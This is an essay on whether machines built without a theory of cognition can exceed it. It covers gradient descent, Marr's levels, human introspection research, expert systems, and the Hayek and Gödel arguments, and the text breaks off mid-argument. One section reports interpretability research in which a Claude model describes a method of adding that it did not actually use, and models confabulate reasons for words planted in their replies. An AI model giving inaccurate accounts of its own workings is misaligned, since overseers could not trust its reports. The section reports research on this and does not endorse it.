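# Whether Building Capable Machines Without Understanding Cognition Shows That They Can Exceed It

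## The claim and its premises

Cognition is what people do when they perceive, remember, learn, reason and decide. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it for more than a century and have no complete theory of it. Engineers have meanwhile built machines without one that do many cognitive tasks well, and a few of them better than any person. People draw different conclusions from this. Some conclude only that building a capable machine does not require a theory of the mind. Others expect the same methods to produce machines that exceed human cognition altogether. Still others think neither conclusion follows, because a machine may do a task well without doing anything that counts as thinking.

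People often ask how anyone could build a mind greater than their own when they do not understand the one they have, and this objection underlies the dispute. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, reports a version of it from a public panel with the physicist Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research. Both thought it was a trick question. They answered that nobody needs to copy the brain and that researchers should look for the underlying principles of intelligence instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI, reject the objection in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the recent successes of AI came from gradient descent, a training method that does not require anyone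 to understand intelligence, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. They add that understanding may or may not help in practice, but that the idea that people need it to produce intelligence "doesn't hold water".

Tegmark and LeCun still require understanding, but of intelligence in general rather than the human mind, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares drop the requirement. Their reply also doesn't fully answer the question above it, which is about *superhuman* AI, because they draw a conclusion only about producing intelligence.

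Gradient descent is a method of training a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, multiplies them by the weights, adds them up and passes the sums through layer after layer. The numbers that come out stand for an answer, such as "cat". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. In training, the computer takes an example with a known answer, measures the error in the network's output, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction, so that *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the measured error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this with further examples, often millions of times. As *The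 neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes it, each weight changes according to its own contribution to the network's overall error. Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate that contribution. One popular image network has over 23 million weights, and the essay *Keep the Future Human* puts the number in today's large systems at billions or trillions. The designers choose the network's layout, the examples, the measure of error and the rule of adjustment. They do not write the steps by which the finished network tells a cat from a dog, because nobody knows how to write them. Earlier researchers tried to write such steps as explicit rules, but the results were limited and brittle, as *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?* recounts.

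### Three readings of "implies"

Someone who says that this success implies something about machines greater than people may mean any of three things. Success without understanding

(a) refutes the claim that understanding is necessary;

(b) makes machines that exceed people more probable;

(c) guarantees such machines.

Reading (a) is a matter of logic. The claim it opposes is that anyone who builds a capable machine must first understand cognition, so a single case of building one without that understanding refutes it. The builders must really have lacked the understanding, though, and the machine must be of the kind the claim covers. A strong chess program whose makers had no theory of the mind refutes the claim that building such a program requires one, but not the claim that building a machine that exceeds people on most cognitive tasks requires one. A defender of necessity can therefore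 restrict the claim to more demanding capabilities, but must then explain why theory becomes indispensable at that point. Some cognitive scientists and philosophers think they have a reason.

Reading (b) is about evidence, so it can be put in terms of probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that a person gives to the claim that theory must come first, *q* the probability that machines will exceed people if the claim is true, and *r* the probability that they will if it is false. The person's overall probability that machines will exceed people is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and on learning that the claim is false they should change it to *r*. With the invented figures *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which is still less likely than not. Someone who believes for other reasons that machines will stall at the human level might set *q* at 0.01 and *r*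 at 0.02. If *p* is still 0.5, their probability rises by only half a percentage point. Someone who never thought theory necessary (*p* = 0) should not change their estimate at all. The size of the effect therefore depends on *r*, and the success of machines built without a theory does not by itself settle what *r* is.

Even a high *r* is not enough for reading (c), because a guarantee requires that the argument's other assumptions hold without exception and that people keep building machines.

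### The four premises

Between "people have built capable machines without understanding cognition" and "machines will exceed human cognition" stand at least these assumptions:

1. **Search.** There is a process that finds solutions its makers do not know.
2. **Test.** The makers have a usable test of success, so that they or the process can tell a better solution from a worse one without knowing beforehand what a good one looks like.
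3. **No ceiling.** Nothing in the process, the test or the task stops improvement at the human level.
4. **Cognition.** Performance of the kind so reached amounts to cognition.

Gradient descent is the leading candidate for the process in premise 1. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes its result as an answer that no engineer chose on purpose and that a simple optimiser stumbled on while adjusting a hundred billion numbers. But the measured error steers every adjustment, so the weights move only towards whatever the measure rewards, which is why premise 1 needs premise 2. The measure also matters to premise 3. If people have labelled the photographs, a perfect score means perfect agreement with their labels, but in the board game Go the rules determine who has won, regardless of human opinion about good play. Premise 3 assumes an answer to how far such differences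 between tests amount to a ceiling.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to conclude that machines will outdo people at tasks, which may be enough for someone who wants to know whether people or machines will be reading X-rays in twenty years. The conclusion that machines will exceed human *cognition* also requires premise 4, unless "cognition" just means whatever gets the tasks done.

Reading (a) requires only that premises 1 and 2 hold in one actual case, plus premise 4 if the claim to be refuted is about minds rather than machines that perform well. Reading (b) requires the premises to be likely to hold together, and this can be much less likely than any one of them holding. For example, four independent premises with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.41. This figure is not a forecast, because these four premises are hardly independent and machines might come to exceed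 people by another route, for instance if someone does find a theory of cognition.

### What there is to understand

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, gave what is still the most useful account of what it means to understand something that processes information. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he illustrates this by describing a supermarket cash register at three levels.

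The top level is the problem, meaning what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying something and returning it should leave the shopper's spending at zero. Marr says these expectations define addition, so addition is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the procedure, which combines a way of writing numbers with a method that works on numbers written that way, such as decimal numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. Roman numerals could express the same sums but would need a much clumsier method. The bottom level is the physical realisation, in gearwheels or transistors. A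 child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register in a quite different material.

Marr argued that the levels are only loosely related, so someone can understand a good deal at one level and very little at the next. He learned this from his own work. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, in which each of its 15 million large Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He later wrote that the theory might be right, but that it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm.

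Applied to people, Marr's scheme defines understanding cognition as having a theory of what problems the mind solves, what procedures it uses to solve them, and how the brain carries out those procedures. Marr also remarks that if researchers really knew how vision works, they should be able to program it on a computer. This makes understanding *sufficient* for building, at least in principle. The everyday objection depends on the converse, that understanding is *necessary* for building, so a person can accept Marr's remark and still reject the objection.

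The complaint that "we do not understand intelligence" is ambiguous in another way, because it may refer to the human mind, intelligence in general, or the machine that somebody has just built. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss all three in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*. They say that scientists know a great deal about single neurons, and that people can explain in ordinary terms why Bob went to the shop alone (he was angry with Alice). But very little is known about the brain's algorithms, which lie between these two scales, at the middle of Marr's levels. They think that people know more about intelligence in general than the public has noticed. Probability theory and computer science have exact answers to such questions as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, or how strongly a piece of evidence favours it.

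How well people understand a machine they have built depends on the machine. Engineers wrote the program for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and one can look at any part of it and see what that part is for. People understand much less about how a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe this gap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines and teach them to students. After training they can read every one of the network's millions of weights, yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how it did its work. Their explanation is that some skills cannot be reduced to a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules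 are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short statement of how to judge a position in Go, so a network that judges positions well has to hold an enormous amount of detail. Many people have studied the insides of networks in the seven years since that paper, but Yudkowsky and Soares still answer "No" in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. They recall that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the problem, and that researchers working on it at the leading laboratories publicly denied this.

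Different machines are counterexamples to different claims. Deep Blue's makers understood their machine thoroughly but had no theory of how a grandmaster thinks. Their success is evidence against the claim that one must understand the human mind to build a capable machine, but not against the claim that one must understand the machine itself. Trained networks are evidence against both claims.

### Performance, competence and exceeding people

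Premise 4 relies on the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes it as the difference between what a system does and what it knows. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows that the past tense is "swam". Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, not because they know nothing about gravity.

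Saying that a network "knows" something may seem to imply that it has a mind, so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour comes to some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity.

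Premise 4 contains two steps, from performance to competence and from competence to cognition, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the second. A cash register that only looked up sums in a huge precomputed list would match an ordinary register on every bill in the list and fail on any other. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, it would have no competence at addition, whereas a network with a general method would, even if no human adds that way. But an ordinary cash register is also competent at addition, and few people would say that it thinks.

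"Exceeding people" is just as vague unless one specifies the tasks and the people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that rates performance and breadth of tasks separately. A "competent" system does as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one exceeds everybody. Each grade can be narrow or general, and a general system must reach that level across most tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, counts as a narrow virtuoso. The split between narrow and general is itself coarse, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

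The choice of people to compare with matters as much. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, give machines and people the same tasks, and record what share of the sample the machine beats on each faculty. Citing Marr, they score what a system accomplishes and leave open how, so the resulting profile records only performance. A machine might beat nearly everyone at reasoning and fall below the median in social cognition. One at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anybody in the sample,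 though Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a professional mathematician, for instance, so a machine could reach the 99th percentile of such a sample and still do worse at mathematics than every professional mathematician.

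## What people can and cannot report about their own thinking

Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can say how. Many people who think we need a theory of the mind before we can build a capable machine reason from experiences like this one. They argue that if people cannot say how they perform a task, nobody can write down the rules for it, and so nobody can program a machine to do it.

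The argument's last step, that people cannot build the machine without knowing the rules, holds if a programmer has to write out every instruction. Gradient descent needs only correctly labelled photographs, and a woman who has no idea how she recognises her sister can still pick out photographs of her sister. People may still be as unable to explain their own thinking as the argument supposes, and the extent of that inability determines which tasks anyone could have programmed by hand.

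### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people can use but cannot state as rules is usually called tacit knowledge. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) quotes Polanyi's example that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill.

David Autor, a labour economist, used the idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. An employer could hand a task to a computer once a programmer had spelled out the worker's steps. Programmers could do this for bookkeeping and repetitive production-line work, but not for cleaning a hotel room or persuading a client. Autor describes two ways round this obstacle. Engineers can change the surroundings so that the task no longer requires the tacit skill, for example by laying out a warehouse so that robots never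 encounter clutter. Or they can build machines that learn from human examples and infer "the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". In 2014 he still thought the difficulties were immense for tasks that require adaptability, common sense and creativity. He was judging how well such learning would work, years before the present language models, and his doubts do not imply that somebody must state the rules first.

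Autor's wording implies that people follow rules they cannot state. Psychologists have also found people who confidently give reasons that did not influence them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled action does not involve following rules.

### Reasons people give for what they did

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report that they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

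In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorised words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

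Nisbett and Wilson also draw on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person had typically tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

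From such cases Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that people explain their choices by applying general theories of cause and effect. For example, people often buy the best-known detergent, so fame is a plausible reason for naming one. These theories are often correct, so people's explanations often are too, but an outsider with the same theory could have guessed as well. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they add that most of the influences they had expected to matter made no difference. They found the effect of position by accident, after failing to sway people with the smell of the garments.

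These results concern groups, so nobody can tell whether position influenced a particular shopper. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals' reports. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. People were no more likely to notice the switch when the two faces looked very different.

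More importantly, independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for their real choices and those they gave for switched ones. The raters did not know which were which. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, so the original choice had left some trace. Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

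Choice blindness, as Johansson and colleagues call the effect, shows that people can fluently and sincerely give reasons for a choice they did not make. It does not follow that ordinary explanations are equally unfounded, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues mention only as a radical reading of their results.

### What people can report

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out in detail a good objection to the stockings study. Shoppers usually inspect a row of goods from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair if it seemed no worse. With identical stockings, this rule always selects the pair on the far right. A shopper who says she chose by quality is then describing her rule truthfully, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks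 compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related point, that sceptics have confused knowing one's decision process with knowing what caused it.

This objection greatly weakens the most famous example. It weakens the word-pair example less, and it doesn't affect the example of the person who says she picked the blonde for her dark hair. Newell and Shanks also draw the stronger conclusion that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree about an *intelligent* unconscious, but reply that this does not rule out unconscious influences altogether.

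A more constructive answer came much earlier from the psychologist Anders Ericsson and from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can report whatever they are attending to at the time. People go wrong when a researcher asks afterwards about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people said on each trial where they were going to put the card, and they put it somewhere else in only 11 of 34,408 trials. In the late 1950s, Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell had recorded students thinking aloud over logic problems and used the records to help design the General Problem Solver, a program that worked through such problems in a similar way.

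But Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts which steps people cannot report. The intermediate steps of recognising something do not normally enter attention, nor do the detailed steps of perception and movement. Steps that a person has repeated often enough become automatic and stop entering attention too. In one study of word learning, people who practised a list for ten extra rounds after mastering it were less likely to report the associations they had used to learn it. As practice makes people better at a task, they therefore become less able to describe how they do it, so the skilled people a programmer would most like to question may be able to report the least. This fits the order in which AI advanced. Researchers wrote working programs for logic and algebra, which people do in deliberate steps, long before machines could tell a dog from a cat.

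Better questioning can recover some of what people miss. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the switched-faces experiment with 30 students, but for one of the three switched choices they handed the photograph back face down and interviewed the student before anyone turned it over. The interviewer led the student back to the moment of choosing and asked what happened, what came next, and how the student knew that the choice was made, but never asked why the student made it. The interviews took 17 to 45 minutes. Students detected 20 of 25 switches (80%) after such an interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without one.

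The difference is large, but the interviewer also performed the trick and so knew which faces were switched. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that transcripts would reveal any hint about the faces, but a transcript shows only hints given in words, not in tone of voice. A more serious problem is that anyone who has spent half an hour recalling a face will remember it better, so noticing the switch shows that people remember what they chose, not that they know what produced the preference. The reports would also be of little use to a programmer. One student looked at the whole face and then at the mouth, and another imagined how the woman would react if he said hello. These descriptions may be accurate, but they leave out how a person finds a mouth in a pattern of light and dark, which no interview can elicit.

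There is more direct evidence on whether experts can supply usable rules. Researchers give an expert a long series of cases and then find the weights *b* in a formula such as

*judgement* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

that best reproduce the expert's judgements, where each *x* is a fact about the case, such as a patient's age or cholesterol level. They compare these weights with the ones the expert claims to use. For 13 professional stockbrokers, Newell and Shanks report, the correlation between the two was only 0.34. In two studies by other researchers, the fitted weights predicted people's further judgements better than their own stated weights did in almost every case. A formula learned from examples of what people did was thus a better guide to them than their own instructions, even though the formula was a crude one.

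Newell and Shanks think that such figures understate what experts know, partly because the experts usually state their weights only once, after hundreds of judgements. They point to a study of family doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of weights, one of them fitted to his or her own decisions, and picked the three that looked most familiar. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. In another study, researchers used structured interviews to learn how 19 flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of them, the rules from the interview predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did. Experts evidently know something about how they judge, and a patient interviewer can draw out more of it. AI researchers spent two decades and a good deal of money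 finding out whether this is enough to build a machine on.

### Dreyfus and the expert systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill does not consist in following rules, even unconsciously. Beginners do rely on rules. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at the speed her instructor has given. With practice she begins to go by the sound of the engine, and eventually she changes gear without thinking about when to do it. On the Dreyfuses' account, she has stopped using the instructor's rule, rather than learned to follow it unconsciously, and responds to each situation as similar to others she has met.

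One argument for this is that people must interpret a rule before they can apply it. "Keep a safe distance" doesn't help a driver who doesn't know what distance is safe in rain or behind a swaying lorry. Further rules for rain and lorries would also need interpreting, so at some point the driver must simply see what to do. The brothers also tested Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. They had him add numbers spoken to him at about one a second while he played a somewhat weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, although the sums left him little attention for working out moves.

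Kaplan's games show that a strong player can do without deliberate calculation. But the player could still be following rules unconsciously, as many linguists believe people follow rules of grammar they cannot state. Introspection cannot settle whether the Dreyfuses or the linguists are right here, because following an unconscious rule feels the same as following no rule. Either way, a programmer who asks the expert for the rules is likely to learn too little.

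From the 1970s onwards, many programmers wrote expert systems, which consisted largely of if-then rules that a "knowledge engineer" had drawn out of a specialist in long interviews. MYCIN, built at Stanford University to advise on serious infections, had several hundred such rules. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had prescribed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments as acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. This result is evidence against the claim that experts cannot put *any* of their skill into rules.

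Problems appeared as the systems grew. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called acquiring knowledge from experts the bottleneck of the whole field. He described experts who would agree to a rule, then recall exceptions when they saw it applied, and then exceptions to those. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to work out which components a customer's order required. By 1987 it had more than six thousand rules, and the company was changing about half of them every year, partly because its products kept changing. The Dreyfuses explained the exceptions by arguing that when an engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert goes back to the ones he learned as a beginner, because those are the only rules he ever had.

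Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) in effect tested this chain of reasoning directly. They built two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one by interviewing a plant pathologist and the other by giving a learning program 290 descriptions of diseased plants with their correct diagnoses. On new plants, the expert's rules ranked the right disease first in 71.8% of cases and the learned rules did so in 97.6%. People still chose which plant features to record and supplied the diagnoses, but the program worked out its own rules. Those rules were if-then statements that anyone could read, so working rules did exist, and the expert had been unable to produce them. This counts against Dreyfus's stronger claim, at least for diagnosing soybean diseases.

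Dreyfus was right about the hand-written rules his contemporaries used. They worked in narrow fields and became unmanageable in broad ones, for roughly the reasons he gave. It is less clear that his argument applies to trained networks. A network does follow rules in the sense that it multiplies and adds as its program dictates, but no line of that program is about driving or chess. It responds to new cases by their similarity to old ones, which is fairly close to what the Dreyfuses say an expert does. They recognised this in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), where they welcomed the return of neural networks but raised a different doubt. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, they argued, so a network will generalise as people do only if it shares the human sense of which similarities matter, and that sense may require a human body and human needs.

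This is a serious argument, but it concerns what a network must have and doesn't require anyone to state rules. Language models are also some evidence against it. They have no bodies and no hunger, yet they answer new questions in ways that people mostly find sensible. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that they learned from text written by people with bodies, and that the text reflects those people's sense of what matters. That is probably true, but it also means that a machine can learn much of that sense from text, which the brothers did not expect.

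### Machines that misdescribe themselves

If performing a task does not depend on being able to report how it is done, machines might also do things they cannot accurately report. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have found an example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. Two calculations ran side by side. One estimated the approximate sum, and the other worked out the exact last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

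Like the shoppers and the detergent buyers, the model gave a plausible explanation based on general knowledge, but it was wrong about how the model had done this sum. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add because training rewarded correct continuations. Nothing in the training required its explanation to match its method. Researchers can examine the network's internal workings to check its report against the calculation, which they cannot do with a shopper.

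Later work suggests that language models can sometimes report their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials at the most favourable setting, but it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Guessing is very unlikely to explain the correct answers, because there were many concepts to name.

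Lindsey also ran a test that closely resembles the switched photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. This is confabulation, but the model's answer evidently depended on that earlier activity as well as on the text of the conversation.

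A model's low score on a test of introspection can reflect a poor question, as Ericsson and Simon argued about people. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into an open model from the Qwen family, which almost always denied that anything had happened. Signs of the injection were present in the model's internal activity but faded in the last layers before the answer. When the researchers first gave the model an accurate description of how such introspection could work, detection rose from under 1% of trials to around 40%, while false alarms increased by less than one percentage point. Newer models may do better, but models did not need this improvement to acquire the skills people use them for.

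### What the limits rule out

One way to build a machine is for someone to look inward, state the procedure they follow and write it into a program. This works only if people can explain how they do the task. They could for logic problems and partly for medical diagnosis, but never for recognising faces. When people can't explain their method, an engineer can still let the machine learn from examples or give it a method that no person uses, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they had it search through enormous numbers of positions.

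Psychologists can still develop a theory of thinking when people cannot accurately report their own. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting which stockings people chose, and most of what psychologists know about vision and memory also comes from experiments that don't rely on introspection. These experiments don't test whether a mind faces some deeper, formal limit on understanding itself.

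Learning from examples still requires a usable test of success. People can supply one for faces and sick soybeans because they recognise a right answer when they see it. But nobody can write down the rules for making a good plan for running an economy over the next thirty years, or label enough good and bad plans for a machine to learn the difference.

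## Whether a mind can fully understand itself

People cannot observe how they recognise a face, but psychologists can study recognition by experiment and may one day explain it. Some philosophers and logicians have argued that such work can never be complete, because no mind could fully understand itself, however good its methods. People who doubt that anyone could build a machine equal to the mind often appeal to these arguments. An argument supports that doubt only if it limits what people can build, and most of these arguments concern only what people can know or prove about themselves.

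### Hayek's argument from complexity

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), argued that a brain explains something by building a model of it, which involves sorting its parts into classes and working out how they behave together. He also argued that anything that sorts objects must be more complex than the objects it sorts. For example, a machine that sorts rods by length must be able to respond differently to many lengths, while each rod has only one. The gap grows quickly with the number of properties. If an object can have or lack each of *n* properties, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so a device that responds differently to each combination of ten properties needs 1,024 responses. Hayek concluded that no brain could fully explain itself or anything else as complex, though a more complex brain might explain ours.

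The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because Hayek counts the classes an object belongs to but the classes a device can tell apart. A sorting machine that responds to a thousand lengths has only one length of its own, so it could measure another machine of the same make. Hayek's conclusion also requires that explaining a brain in full means representing everything it would do in every possible situation. A brain has no room for such a list, but an explanation can be much shorter than a list of everything it explains. Hayek points out that if the largest number a calculating machine can show is 999,999,999, there are 500,000,000 pairs of numbers that add up to that figure alone. Yet a few pages of diagrams explain how the machine does all of these sums. A device can also contain a complete description of itself without contradiction, and programmers sometimes write programs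 that print their own text. But a device cannot in general run through all its own operations in advance using no more memory or time than the operations themselves require.

Hayek accepted part of this. He distinguished explaining the *principle* on which something works from explaining it in detail. Physicists know how waves form on water, but probably nobody will ever predict the exact shape of a wave at a particular place in the ocean. He thought people might similarly understand in general terms how the brain works without being able to predict what a particular brain will do next. On Marr's scheme, a theory of the mind's problems, procedures and physical machinery would be a theory of cognition even if nobody could use it to predict what a particular person will say.

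Hayek's limit applies to a brain working alone. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but most people can on paper. Scientists likewise keep records, use computers and divide up the work. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory from the individual brain to science, whose knowledge is more than a simple sum of what each scientist contributes. A thousand researchers might together hold an account of one brain that is too detailed for any of them to hold alone. Hayek could reply that they still can't explain themselves as a group, but they don't need to do that to explain a mind.

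Hayek held that his argument did not rule out building a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do, though he admitted that this sounded paradoxical. He compared it to building a calculating machine, whose makers don't know the answers beforehand but know that the answers will accord with the principles they built in. He assumed that the makers would know the principle on which the brain works, which puts him closer to Tegmark and LeCun than to Yudkowsky and Soares. But his argument about complexity gives no reason for this assumption, because it concerns how much detail a brain can represent.

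### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds are not machines

A better-known argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. The system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial from it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that at least one true statement about whole numbers has no proof in it.

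Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system *S*, a statement *G* that amounts to "*G* has no proof in *S*". If *S* proved *G*, *G* would be false, and *S* would have proved a falsehood. So if *S* proves only truths, *G* has no proof in *S* and is therefore true. *G* is more than a play on words, because it is equivalent to a claim that a certain equation has no solutions in whole numbers. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

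The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. He held that every machine is a concrete version of a formal system, with its initial assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules. So for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, he argued, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that people can see is true. An engineer could add the formula to the machine's axioms, but this would make a different machine with a different unprovable formula. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and also suggested that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain.

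If Lucas and Penrose were right, no computer could exactly match the mind, regardless of who built it or how. But this limit would be narrow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect, and so different from it. A machine could fail to prove its own Gödel statement and still read X-rays and design bridges better than any person. The argument therefore leaves room for machines that exceed people on most cognitive tasks.

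Most logicians also think the argument fails, because people see only that *G* is true if *S* is consistent, and *S* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, they must also know that *S* is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Lucas needs to know it of a system that can prove everything the human mind can prove. If the mind is such a system, by the second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas would therefore have to know something about himself that he could not prove if he were a machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to him before he published.

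Lucas agreed that people contradict themselves, but replied that these contradictions are mistakes, which people withdraw when they notice them. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could assert anything, whereas people reject some claims. This is a good reason to think that people are not hopelessly inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that they are consistent, because a contradiction may go unnoticed for years. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only "unassailable" truths count, but he gives no clear test for identifying these truths.

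Penrose also has a second version of the argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers set out in steps:

1. Suppose I know that my reasoning is equivalent to a formal system *F*.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so *F* is sound.
3. If I add to *F* the true statement that I am equivalent to *F*, the result, *F*′, is sound too.
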